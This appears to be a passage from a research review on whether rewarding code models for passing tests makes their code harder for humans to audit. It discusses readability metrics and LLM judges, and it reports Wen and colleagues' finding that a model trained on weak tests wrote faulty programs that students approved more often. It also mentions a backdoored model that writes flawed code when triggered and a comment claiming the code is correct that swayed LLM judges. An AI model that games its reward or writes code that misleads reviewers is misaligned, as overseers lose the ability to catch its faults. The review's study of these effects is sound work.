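The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is zero for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.52 for 30%. An auditor who approves correct and incorrect programs equally often has a d′ of zero, and a higher d′ means a better ability to tell them apart. The second share in the formula is the false approval rate. The following numbers are invented:

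| Situation | Correct programs approved | Incorrect programs approved | Accuracy if half are correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs from the reference model | 80% | 30% | 75% | 1.37 |
| Programs from the trained model | 80% | 48% | 66% | 0.89 |
| Reference model, more lenient auditors | 90% | 47% | 71.5% | 1.36 |

When auditors review the trained model's programs, they approve just as many correct programs but many more incorrect ones, and d′ falls from about 1.37 to about 0.89. The lenient auditors have almost the same false approval rate as these auditors, but they approve more correct programs too. Their d′ therefore hardly changes, which means they can still tell correct programs from incorrect ones about as well as before. Their leniency would still put more faulty programs into use, so a study should report the false approval rate as well as d′.

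In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged short, model-written statements about what a function should return. They accepted 74% of the correct statements and 51% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.62, where 0 would mean they couldn't tell correct statements from incorrect ones.

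A study needs many judgements to measure d′ precisely. If auditors in the invented example judged 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs from each model, the drop from 1.37 to 0.89 would be only about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop, the study would need about 260 judgements of correct programs and 260 of incorrect programs for each model. It would need more if each person judged many programs, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

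### What a valid test of a training method needs

A fair test compares programs that the reference model and the trained model wrote for the same problems, so that researchers don't mistake a change in which problems the model solves for a change in how it writes. Researchers should assign programs to auditors at random and show each auditor only one solution to each problem, since seeing one solution would help the auditor check the other.

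The two sets of programs also need to have the same proportion of correct programs. A trained model usually gets more problems right, so a random sample of its programs would contain fewer faults for auditors to miss. Researchers can select the same numbers of correct and incorrect programs from each model. They need stronger tests than the ones used in training to identify the correct programs, or they will include programs that exploited weak tests.

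Even then, the faults may differ, because a better model may make subtler mistakes that are hard to spot even in clear code. Researchers can instead plant the same fault in correct programs from both models, as in the two leap-year functions, where the wrong numbers produced identical errors. This isolates the effect of how the code is written, but planted faults may not resemble the mistakes models make. A study that uses both planted faults and models' own mistakes can show whether training made the code harder to read, the mistakes harder to see, or both.

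Auditors should not know which model wrote each program. About half the programs should be incorrect, the order should be random, and auditors should be told only that some programs are incorrect. If very few were incorrect, the study would need a huge number of programs to estimate the false approval rate. Faults may be rarer in ordinary work, and people may also be less alert there, so the study can compare two models more reliably than it can predict how many faults a company's reviewers will miss.

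Auditors need the same time limit for every program. Otherwise they can spend longer on obscure code and catch as many faults as they do in clear code, which would hide the difference in readability. Researchers can set the limit by running a small trial first to find a time in which auditors catch many, but not all, of the faults in clear code. If auditors catch nearly all the faults or almost none, the two models will look alike even if one writes much clearer code.

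## Whether automatic readability scores predict human understanding

Testing people on code is too slow to do during training. Each round of the Amazon training described earlier produced 8,192 programs, so an auditor who spent two minutes on each would need about 273 hours per round. Researchers therefore use readability scores, which are meant to predict how easily people will understand a program. The scores come from a formula, a trained model or an LLM judge (a language model asked to rate code). The best current scores agree moderately with people's ratings of code, but there is much less evidence that they predict whether people understand it.

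### Scores that count features of the code

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function and equals its number of decision points plus one. The direct leap-year function has two `if` statements, so it scores 3. The compressed one has a single choice, between 16 and 4, so it scores 2. A lower score is supposed to mean simpler code, so the compressed function rates better, even though a wrong number is much harder to notice in it. Mistakenly replacing 16 with 8 leaves the score at 2, because the change adds no path.

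In 2017, the code-analysis company SonarSource introduced Cognitive Complexity as a measure of how hard code is to understand. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) describes its rules. Each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, adds one point, plus another for each level of nesting. A loop with a condition inside it therefore scores 3, one for the loop and two for the condition. A statement that chooses among ten cases adds one point, compared with about ten under cyclomatic complexity. The direct leap-year function scores 2 and the compressed one scores 1, so the compressed version again gets the better score.

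The Maintainability Index combines several counts, and higher values are better. A common version is

171 − 5.2 × ln(Halstead volume) − 0.23 × cyclomatic complexity − 16.2 × ln(lines of code)

The Halstead volume grows with the total number of operators and values in the code and the number of distinct ones. The direct leap-year function has six lines and the compressed one has two, and this difference alone gives the compressed version a 17.8-point advantage. The other two terms also favour it. Halving the number of lines adds 11.2 points, about as much as removing 49 decision points, so this index largely rewards short code.

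Another approach is to count the warnings from a static analyzer, a tool that reports likely faults and style problems without running the program. The count depends heavily on the tool's rules. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) ran analyzers on 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, and on functions that language models wrote from the same descriptions. In the human-written C code, more than a third of the warnings came from a single rule, which flags any function with two neighbouring inputs of the same type because a caller could swap them by mistake. Such functions are common even in C's standard library.

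### Scores based on human ratings

Other scores come from models that learn to predict people's ratings. Buse and Weimer developed the first of these from 121 students' ratings of 100 short Java snippets. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* that it used 25 structural features, such as indentation and line length. Scalabrino et al. (2018) describe the usual procedure as measuring such features and then training a classifier to label each snippet "readable" or "non-readable". Their own model also uses information about the words in the code.

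Researchers can use an LLM as a judge without training it on ratings. They give it the code and a list of things to consider, such as naming and structure, and ask for a score and often a short explanation. Because the judge can take meaning into account, it could in principle detect misleading names or needlessly indirect calculations. Its scores may not match human judgement, but researchers can test this against existing ratings.

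### Tests against human performance

A study led by Simone Scalabrino tested whether 121 measures of code, documentation and developers' experience captured how well people understood code. None did, based on 444 evaluations from 63 developers, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Three Papers on Readability* (2021). Combining the measures helped somewhat, but the result was still far from accurate enough for practical use. Muñoz Barón and colleagues add that a later reanalysis of the same data, using different statistical methods, found small but statistically significant correlations between features of the code and how well people understood it.

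In *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026), developers first said whether they understood a Java snippet and then answered questions about it. They said they understood it in 69.5% of cases but got at least half the questions right in only 50.2%. So in at least 19% of cases, they said they understood the code but got fewer than half the questions right. A readability score that perfectly predicted developers' opinions would be wrong in those cases too.

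Cognitive Complexity did better in a meta-analysis by Muñoz Barón and colleagues, which combined ten studies covering 427 snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Cognitive Complexity had a correlation of 0.54 with the time people took, −0.29 with their ratings of how understandable the code was, and only −0.13 with the share of tasks they got right. The correlation with correctness varied widely between studies, from −0.52, where people did worse on code with higher complexity scores, as expected, to +0.57, where they did better.

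Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people may have spent longer on difficult snippets and so still reached the right answer. If so, the same difficulty could cause more mistakes in an audit with a time limit. The meta-analysis cannot settle this, because only one of its ten data sets came from people looking for bugs, and that set had six snippets.

The correlation with time may also partly reflect length, since longer functions usually have more branches and take longer to read. Improta and colleagues found that length mattered a lot in human-written Java, although they compared complexity with analyzer warnings rather than with human understanding. Adjusting for the number of lines weakened the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and the number of warnings from about 0.49 to 0.13, and the correlation for the Maintainability Index from −0.51 to −0.01.

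The adjustment estimates how closely two quantities, x and y, are related among programs of similar length, z:

adjusted correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

Here r_xy is the original correlation of 0.49 between complexity and warnings, and r_yz is the correlation of 0.55 between length and warnings. If complexity and length have a correlation of about 0.76, the formula gives the adjusted figure of 0.13. The number of lines therefore accounts for most of the correlation between complexity and warnings. The language models' functions were about half as long as the human ones and scored better on the Maintainability Index. Improta and colleagues attribute the better scores to compactness rather than to better engineering.

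### Tests against human ratings

Even a perfect model could not match human ratings exactly, because people disagree. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) reports that in earlier studies, one person's ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.5 with the group's average. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of the evaluations in existing data sets contradicted themselves. Measurements of people's performance are noisy too, and *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) argues that this noise explains much of the poor accuracy of models trained to predict comprehension.

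Early LLM judges' readability ratings matched people's poorly. Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested ten models on 656 snippets that people had already rated. The judges' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. In Java, the older model by Scalabrino et al. did slightly better, at 0.31. The judges rated 65% of snippets readable, compared with 44% for people. The judges' explanations mostly mentioned comments, naming and layout, and much less often complexity or overall clarity.

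Six of those ten models were small, and the rest are now well out of date. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, tested a much newer judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, on six sets of human ratings with 1,100 programs in total. They used the best simple prompt from Ouédraogo and colleagues' study and averaged three answers for each program. The figures below are rank correlations, which compare the order in which a score and people place the programs:

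| Source of the ratings | Programs | GPT-6.1 Sol | Scalabrino et al.'s model | Number of statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBJP | 17 | 0.76 | 0.33 | −0.59 |
| Buse and Weimer | 100 | 0.21 | 0.69 | −0.14 |
| Scalabrino et al. | 200 | 0.49 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Dorn | 360 | 0.52 | 0.59 | −0.23 |
| Schnappinger | 304 | 0.65 | 0.41 | −0.57 |
| JetBrains | 119 | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.28 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.49 | −0.36 |

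With an average of 0.54, the judge matches the group's opinion about as closely as one typical human rater does, a large improvement on the earlier judges. However, it did worst on the shortest snippets, and its best result comes from only 17 programs. In the Schnappinger data, which consist of whole Java classes, counting statements predicts the ratings almost as well as the judge does. The Dorn result may also overstate the judge's ability because that data set mixes languages. People rated CUDA much less readable than Python or Java, so a judge could do fairly well by rating most CUDA programs lowest.

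Wang and Barr's own score had a higher average, 0.64, on data sets they left out when fitting it. The score is a weighted sum of 11 features. Some are traditional, such as the length of the longest line, and others use a language model to measure how unexpected particular names and values are. The test was not entirely independent, because Wang and Barr had used all six data sets to choose the features.

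They also give an example much like the compressed leap-year function. A short program finds the day of the week using month offsets stored as characters in a text string. All five developers who rated it gave it 1 out of 5, but four older trained models ranked it above at least 74% of the 1,100 programs, and one ranked it above 92%. A current language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified it as hard to read.

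Researchers can also test whether a language model understands the code itself, rather than ask it for a rating. Rong and colleagues gave nine models the same questions that the 63 developers had answered. Given one snippet that people had understood and one that they had not, GPT-4o's results would rank the understood one higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, calling every snippet understandable would have scored 72.6%. GPT-4o scored 72.2%, which Rong and colleagues cite as evidence of partial agreement. The models they tested are old, but a newer model may understand almost any code, in which case its success would reveal little about what people find difficult.

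### Comparing versions of the same program

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes differences in average reward between problems. A readability score therefore contributes nothing to training by ranking solutions to easy problems above solutions to hard ones. It has to distinguish clear from obscure solutions to the same problem, and the correlations above do not test this directly.

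In their second experiment, Wang and Barr altered 200 classes from well-maintained projects in 13 ways that should make code harder to read, such as replacing names, removing comments or adding irrelevant code. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the altered version a lower score than the original in 95.5% of Java cases and 92.7% of Python cases. The model by Scalabrino et al. did so in 61% of Java cases, and in only 24% of those where the names had changed. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) likewise found that all nine language models it tested responded to missing comments and obscure names.

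This is good evidence that LLM judges can detect obvious damage. But as Wang and Barr point out, garbled names and irrelevant code are easy to spot, and the judges were much less reliable with subtler differences between unaltered programs. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol identified a one-letter name, unexplained values and an overlong line in a three-statement snippet but still gave it 18 out of 20, while people had given it an average of 2.6 out of 5, near the bottom of its data set.

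Judges can also respond to changes that should not matter. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had six language models judge whether programs were correct, before and after superficial changes. The programs were human solutions to contest problems in five languages, with all comments removed. Adding a comment that declared the code correct raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false approval rate for Python from 19.3% to 34.7%. Replacing variable names with random 24-letter strings raised it to 31.0%, although such names are useless to a human reader. Asking the judges to write tests first did not remove these effects.

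The comment also raised the share of correct programs that Claude approved from 64.2% to 82.8%. Claude's d′ barely changed, from 1.23 to 1.34, so the comment mainly made Claude more lenient. In training, that leniency would still reward programs with the comment over solutions without it. Moon and colleagues tested older models on judging correctness, so newer models judging readability may be less affected by such a comment.

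### Why training on a score makes it less reliable

Suppose a readability score has a correlation of 0.25 with true legibility among a model's solutions to one problem, and both follow bell curves. If a developer used the score for best-of-n selection, drawing 16 programs and keeping the one that ranks highest, the chosen program would score about 1.77 standard deviations above average. Selection would still improve legibility, but only by 0.25 × 1.77, or about 0.44, standard deviations, a quarter of the gain in score.

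Training can do worse than this because it changes which programs the model writes. In another invented example, a score is the sum of true legibility and the number of reassuring comments, each in suitable units. Across human-written programs, the two are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 for legibility and 1/3 for comments. The score then has a correlation of 0.95 with legibility, far higher than that of any real score above. But a model could raise its score by 3 points by adding reassuring comments, without making its code any easier to check.

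Whether a score is a safe reward therefore depends on how easily the model can raise it without making its code more legible, as well as on how well it correlates with legibility in existing code. Human programmers rarely rewrite a calendar rule as an obscure test for multiples of 25, so in human code fewer branches may often mean simpler logic. A reward for low cyclomatic complexity would favour solutions like the compressed leap-year function, and the more common they became, the less accurately the score would predict legibility. A weak score is especially vulnerable because most of what raises it has little to do with legibility.

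### Using scores in a training study

Researchers can guard against some of these problems by reporting results with and without an adjustment for length. The unadjusted result matters because people rated longer code as less readable in all six data sets, and shortening a program can help its readers. If a score improves only because programs became shorter, researchers should say so and check whether the programs also became denser. Kadam also recommends reporting scores both for all programs and for the correct ones alone, because a program that does almost nothing can look very simple.

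A study should also keep at least one measure out of training and use it only to check the result. This measure should work differently from the reward. Cognitive Complexity would be a poor check on cyclomatic complexity, for example, because the compressed leap-year function scores better on both. In Kadam's experiments, models revised their code in response to analyzer warnings. The revised code had fewer warnings, which alone would have looked like a clear success, but an LLM judge rated it lower for every model.

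The most important check is to have people audit a sample of the programs in the kind of timed test described earlier. Some of the sample should come from the highest-scoring programs, where any tricks the model has learned are most likely to appear. If scores rise but auditors catch no more faults, the score has stopped measuring how well people understand the code.

Automatic scores still have advantages over human tests. A formula produces the same score for the same code every time, so other researchers can repeat the measurement exactly. Researchers can also use the scores to identify what changed, such as deeper nesting or longer lines, and to choose which programs to give to auditors.

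Automatic scores can reveal small average differences in legibility between models that they would miss between individual programs. Suppose training lowered legibility by 0.3 standard deviations and a score had a correlation of 0.25 with legibility. The average score would fall by only 0.075 standard deviations, but a study with about 2,800 programs from each model would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Paying people to audit that many programs would be expensive, but scoring them would be easy. The calculation assumes that the score relates to legibility in the same way before and after training. That assumption is more plausible when the reward depends only on tests than when it includes the score, although test-only training could still change features, such as length, that affect the score.

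## What training on test results did to code in experiments

In the main experiment with human checkers, from 2024, students checked a model's programs from before and after training on test results. They approved many more incorrect programs after the model had trained on two easy tests per problem, but the increase was much smaller when training used all the available tests. Later studies have mostly measured the code's structure instead of having people check it. In one such study from 2026, programs usually became slightly less complex after training.

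### Training on two easy tests

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether training on human approval makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train such a model, so they used tests instead. In a pilot study, people checking programs had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. The researchers therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

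The problems came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Wen and colleagues counted a test as easy if many of the starting model's programs passed it, so they trained on the tests that caught the fewest mistakes. The reward from these tests had a correlation of 0.59 with people's later verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). Passing all the tests had a lower correlation, 0.49.

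Wen and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, which is small and old by current standards. They first trained it to imitate correct APPS solutions, then used reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems.

The auditors were ten students with Python experience, most of them studying computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it and write tests. They did not know which model had written the program, and nobody saw the same problem twice. The website blocked copying so that students could not paste the code into ChatGPT. They rated their confidence that each program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

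| | Starting model | After training on two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The false approval rates cover only problems that both models got wrong, about 100 of the study's 250, so a change in which problems the model solved cannot explain the difference. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes with the trained model's programs. A test comparing each student's two error rates gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

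The students' approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share of correct programs barely changed. Each extra approval adds an error if the program is incorrect and removes one if it is correct. Approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. The students had become worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones (their d′ fell), not just more lenient.

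The payments encouraged students to give a verdict even when they were unsure. A correct verdict with full confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1, while answering "unsure" earned $2. A student who couldn't tell whether a program was correct could expect to earn $5 on average by guessing and claiming to be certain. A real auditor might reject a program when in doubt, so false approval rates could be lower in ordinary work. But the payments were the same for both models, so they do not explain why the false approval rate rose.

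### Why students approved the faulty programs

Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity than the starting model's. They argue that students who could not follow the code had to rely more on testing it, which then misled them.

In one problem, a list contains only the numbers 1 and −1, and the program must decide whether rearranging the list could make a given stretch of it add up to zero. The starting model's program sorted the list and put its decision rule in a helper function called `check`, which looked only at the two ends of the stretch. This made the mistake easy to find, since the two end numbers don't determine the sum of a longer stretch. The trained model's program had no helper functions and kept a running total inside nested loops. Students put more effort into testing this program, but it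 passed all their tests and they wrongly approved it. It passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

The students' tests did little to expose incorrect programs because the model had trained on similar tests. Its incorrect programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, whereas the starting model's incorrect programs typically failed the first one. Similarly, if a model had trained on the four leap-year tests described earlier, an auditor would learn almost nothing new by trying the same years.

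The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first. In one problem, people queue to buy cinema tickets with notes of different values, and the program must determine whether the clerk can always give change. The starting model's program read the notes of the previous two customers without checking that there were any, and students noticed this quickly. The trained model's program included such a check but was still wrong. It passed five of a student's tests, and the student approved it.

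It is hard to tell how much of the harm came from obscure code. Suppose students approve 60% of incorrect programs that pass simple tests and 15% of those that fail them. If training raises the share of incorrect programs that pass from one third to three quarters, the false approval rate rises from 30% to about 49%, even if no program becomes harder to read. These numbers are invented, but the real rise was similar. The same shift could also raise the average complexity of incorrect programs, if those that pass the tests tend to be more elaborate than those that fail.

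The students seem to have shifted only slightly from reading to testing. They spent 18 seconds longer on each of the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Researchers could separate the two effects by letting some auditors only read the programs and others only run them. Training should make the readers' verdicts much worse if the main problem is obscure code, but it should harm the testers' verdicts more if the main problem is that programs now pass simple tests.

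Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activity, using a small classifier called a probe. Earlier research had used this method on a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Given one flawed and one sound program from that model, the probe ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. On Wen and colleagues' model, whose flaws arose during ordinary optimisation, the method did little better than guessing.

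### Training on all the tests

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only when its program passed all the APPS tests for the problem. This reward also depended only on test results, but far fewer faulty programs could earn it.

Students judged programs from this model on 160 of the 250 problems. The model solved more problems than before training, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had after training on two tests. The students were also more confident, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Wen and colleagues conclude that the imperfect reward taught the model trained on two tests to exploit weaknesses in human checking.

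This suggests that weak tests caused most of the rise in the false approval rate. If rewarding results were equally harmful whatever the tests, both versions of the training should have raised the rate by similar amounts. The control experiment is as important as the main result for anyone deciding how to train a model, because it points to better tests as a remedy that does not require measuring readability.

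The control experiment was too small to show that training on good tests is harmless. Suppose both models got 65 of the 160 problems wrong and students approved about 30% of the faulty programs. The difference between the two false approval rates would then have a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the study could easily miss a real increase of ten points.

Wen and colleagues also reported figures for helper functions and complexity only for the model trained on two tests. The model trained on all the tests may have written equally tangled code, and students may have caught its mistakes because its faulty programs failed their tests. If so, auditors who cannot easily run a program might still have trouble finding its mistakes. In a later experiment on grade-school mathematics, covered below, people had only the written solutions to judge from.

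Most real training falls between these two versions. The Amazon team used up to 50 tests per problem, far more than two. But Yu and colleagues showed that even the tests in a respected benchmark can miss many faults.

### The dispute over the training set-up

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argued that flaws in the training set-up may have produced much of the effect. They found that the training code allowed only 384 tokens for the problem and another 384 for the program. About 30% of the problem descriptions were longer than this, so the model never saw the end of them. (Their summary gives a figure of about 35%.)

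Chandna and colleagues suggest two ways these limits could have made the code harder to read. The model may have learned to write densely because the limit would cut off longer programs, making them fail. It may also have added extra conditions to handle cases described in the missing text. Neither habit would show that rewarding test results makes code hard to read in general. Still, the researchers would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits explained most of the effect on programming.

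The failed replication covered the paper's task in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, not the programming experiment. The reward model had not seen the stories, and the model in training had seen only their opening sections, which in about 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question.

Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they used the new set-up with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or its prompt. They did not ask people to judge any of the answers, so the replication did not test whether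 training made mistakes more convincing.

The only accuracy measured for programming was the starting model's, which was 35%, similar to the original result. If the trained model was right about as often, the students did worse than they would have by rejecting every program without reading it. That would have made them wrong about 35% of the time, instead of 45.7%.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately included flaws in the rewards to imitate supervision by people with limited time or information. In programming, the flaw represented the limited time people have to write tests. They had not told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and they still regard the effect on human judges as unintended. They also said that popular training software commonly shortens text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have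 this problem. But they accepted that people could disagree about what counts as intended deception.

Students approved far more of this model's faulty programs after it had trained on two tests, and that result stands whatever the cause. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training would have the same effect, because the tests were unusually weak and the length limits unusually tight. But the control model probably trained under the same limits. If so, the limits alone cannot explain why it misled students so much less.

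Other researchers could settle part of the dispute without recruiting anyone. Wen and colleagues have released the model trained on two tests, so others could count the helper functions in its correct programs as well as its incorrect ones. They could also train a new version with longer limits to see whether the code becomes less dense.

### Complexity before and after training

*CoRe-Code* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured cyclomatic complexity before and after reinforcement learning. Its system uses two language models, a planner that outlines a solution and a coder that turns the outline into a program. The planner's reward depended on how many tests the resulting programs passed and on an estimate of how efficiently they would run. The coder's reward was the share of tests its program passed, plus a bonus for low memory use if the program passed every test. Both rewards therefore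 included efficiency as well as test results, and neither directly measured readability.

Dou and colleagues compared the full system with the original models working alone. They used two models of about seven billion parameters, one for general use and one specialised in code, and four sets of programming problems. The table gives the average complexity of the programs:

| Problems | General model, before | General model, after | Code model, before | Code model, after |
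|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| MBPP | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| CodeContests | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| CodeForces | 6.9 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

Complexity fell in seven of the eight comparisons, by between 0.1 and 0.5. It rose by 0.3 for the general model on CodeForces, the hardest set. Across all eight comparisons, complexity fell by an average of 0.3, or about one decision point for every three programs.

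The system probably changed how programs were structured, because the increase in passing programs does not seem to explain the whole fall in complexity. On CodeContests, the code model's first-attempt success rate rose from 21.3% to 27.4%, while average complexity fell by 0.4 from 5.2. If the average complexity of passing programs and of failing programs had each stayed the same, failing programs would have had to be about 6.6 points more complex than passing ones. Passing programs would then have had an average complexity of about zero, but the lowest possible value is 1.

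But the change may not have come from training on tests. Adding a planner could make programs simpler, since it outlines the steps, conditions and loops before the coder starts. The reward for efficient programs could also discourage unnecessary loops. Dou and colleagues tested the accuracy of the planner and coder without reinforcement learning, but they did not report how complex the resulting programs were, which would have helped separate the planner's effect from that of reinforcement learning.

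These results do not contradict those of Wen and colleagues, who found higher complexity among incorrect programs after training on only two tests, because Dou and colleagues averaged over programs in general and used a richer reward. Lower complexity also does not show that people would find more faults, since the complexity score poorly predicts whether people understand code correctly.

Many training studies do not measure the structure of the code. Ouyang and colleagues carried out more than 20 training runs on four models, comparing five kinds of reward, but evaluated the programs only by whether they passed tests. They acknowledge that this does not capture readability or maintainability. Rewarding similarity to a concise reference solution tended to shorten the responses of models that write from left to right. A reward can therefore affect response length without measuring it directly,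 though the code itself may be no shorter.

### No comparable test of a recent model

No newer study appears to have had people audit a recent model's code before and after training on test results. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is therefore still the closest evidence, even though it used a small model, short programs and only ten students. Results for current models could be better or worse. These models make fewer simple mistakes, so their remaining faults may be harder to find, but developers may train them on better tests and with much longer limits.

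A useful follow-up would compare three versions of a current model: one before reinforcement learning, one trained on a few weak tests, and one trained on thorough tests. Both trained versions would use the same problems and the same number of training steps. Researchers could measure the structure of correct and incorrect programs from each version, and plant the same faults in some of the correct ones. If auditors missed more planted faults in programs from the version trained on thorough tests than in those from before reinforcement learning, that would be much stronger evidence that rewarding test results makes code harder to check even when the tests are good.

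## How well people check code that a model wrote

An auditor may miss a fault in a model's program because the code is hard to read, like the compressed leap-year function, because someone else wrote the code and the auditor knows too little about it, or because there is too much code to read properly in the time available. Only the first is a loss of legibility in the code itself. The other two would cause trouble even if the model wrote as clearly as the best human programmer, and changing how developers train the model would not make an auditor familiar with its code.

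Researchers can test the effects of readability, authorship and volume separately. To test readability, they give people who didn't write the code equal time to check versions that differ in readability. To test authorship, they compare people who wrote the code with people who didn't, using equally clear code. To test volume, they have reviewers check similar programs with less time for each. Unnecessary length within one program counts here as poor readability rather than volume, because the reviewer has to read it all to check a single task. Most of the recent experiments on model-written code study authorship.

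### Code that the reader did not write

Oertel and colleagues gave 35 students, academic staff and professional developers three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted faults in both solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them. The faults included off-by-one errors and reversed conditions. Participants did not know this test was coming, so they had no reason to study the code unusually closely.

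| | Own code | Code produced with the model | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of reported faults that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants were about 20% faster with their own code than with generated code and found about 11% more of the faults (8.5 percentage points). After adjusting for the task, the order and the participants' experience, Oertel and colleagues estimate that people needed 22% less time per fault in their own code, but the size of this advantage is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 1% to 38%). The difference between generated and unseen code is much clearer. People needed 52% less time per fault in code they had generated than in unseen code (interval about 40% to 62%).

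The result for unseen code matters most for auditing, because auditors usually had no part in producing the code they read. Participants missed a third of the faults, although they knew there were some and had only one short method to search. The difficulty of reading generated code is unlikely to explain this, because a model also wrote the unseen solutions to two of the three tasks. One participant found the unseen code easier than the code they had generated and cited this as a reason to prefer human-written code, but a model had written both.

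The experiment may exaggerate how much familiarity helps in a real audit. Participants said they found 59% of the detected faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in generated code. Remembering helps with planted faults because the code has changed since the participant last saw it, but it would not reveal a mistake the programmer made when first writing the code.

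The model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In trials, it failed one of the tasks on all ten first attempts. Oertel and colleagues note that a stronger model could either reduce people's understanding, by leaving them fewer mistakes to correct, or improve it, by writing code closer to what they expected. People who kept more of the model's code and copied more of the task description into their requests took longer to find faults.

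Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets that a question included. The table shows the average scores:

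| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap was in how well people recognised their own code, which mainly tests memory. The last two questions are more relevant to an auditor, who has the code to hand. Agent users were much worse at explaining what a snippet was for but about as good at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy.

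Delegating work to a model may also affect people's ability to check other code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers, whom Anthropic describes as mostly junior, to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors. Those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower (p = 0.010). The quiz measured knowledge of the library, so the result concerns the auditor's skills, not the clarity of model-written code. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who simply had it write the code, though participants chose how to use it.

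### Code that nobody in the test had written

Of the studies covered here, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tests readability most directly. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some of them with an AI assistant. In the second phase, new developers each received one of these programs at random and extended it without AI. None of them had written the code they received, so authorship could not explain any difference between those who received AI-assisted code and those who did not. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

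The second group took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not the original developer had used AI. Borg and colleagues measured quality with an automatic score that penalises patterns known to make code harder to maintain. They conclude that any benefit from AI use was at most small and very uncertain, and they saw no consistent sign of harm.

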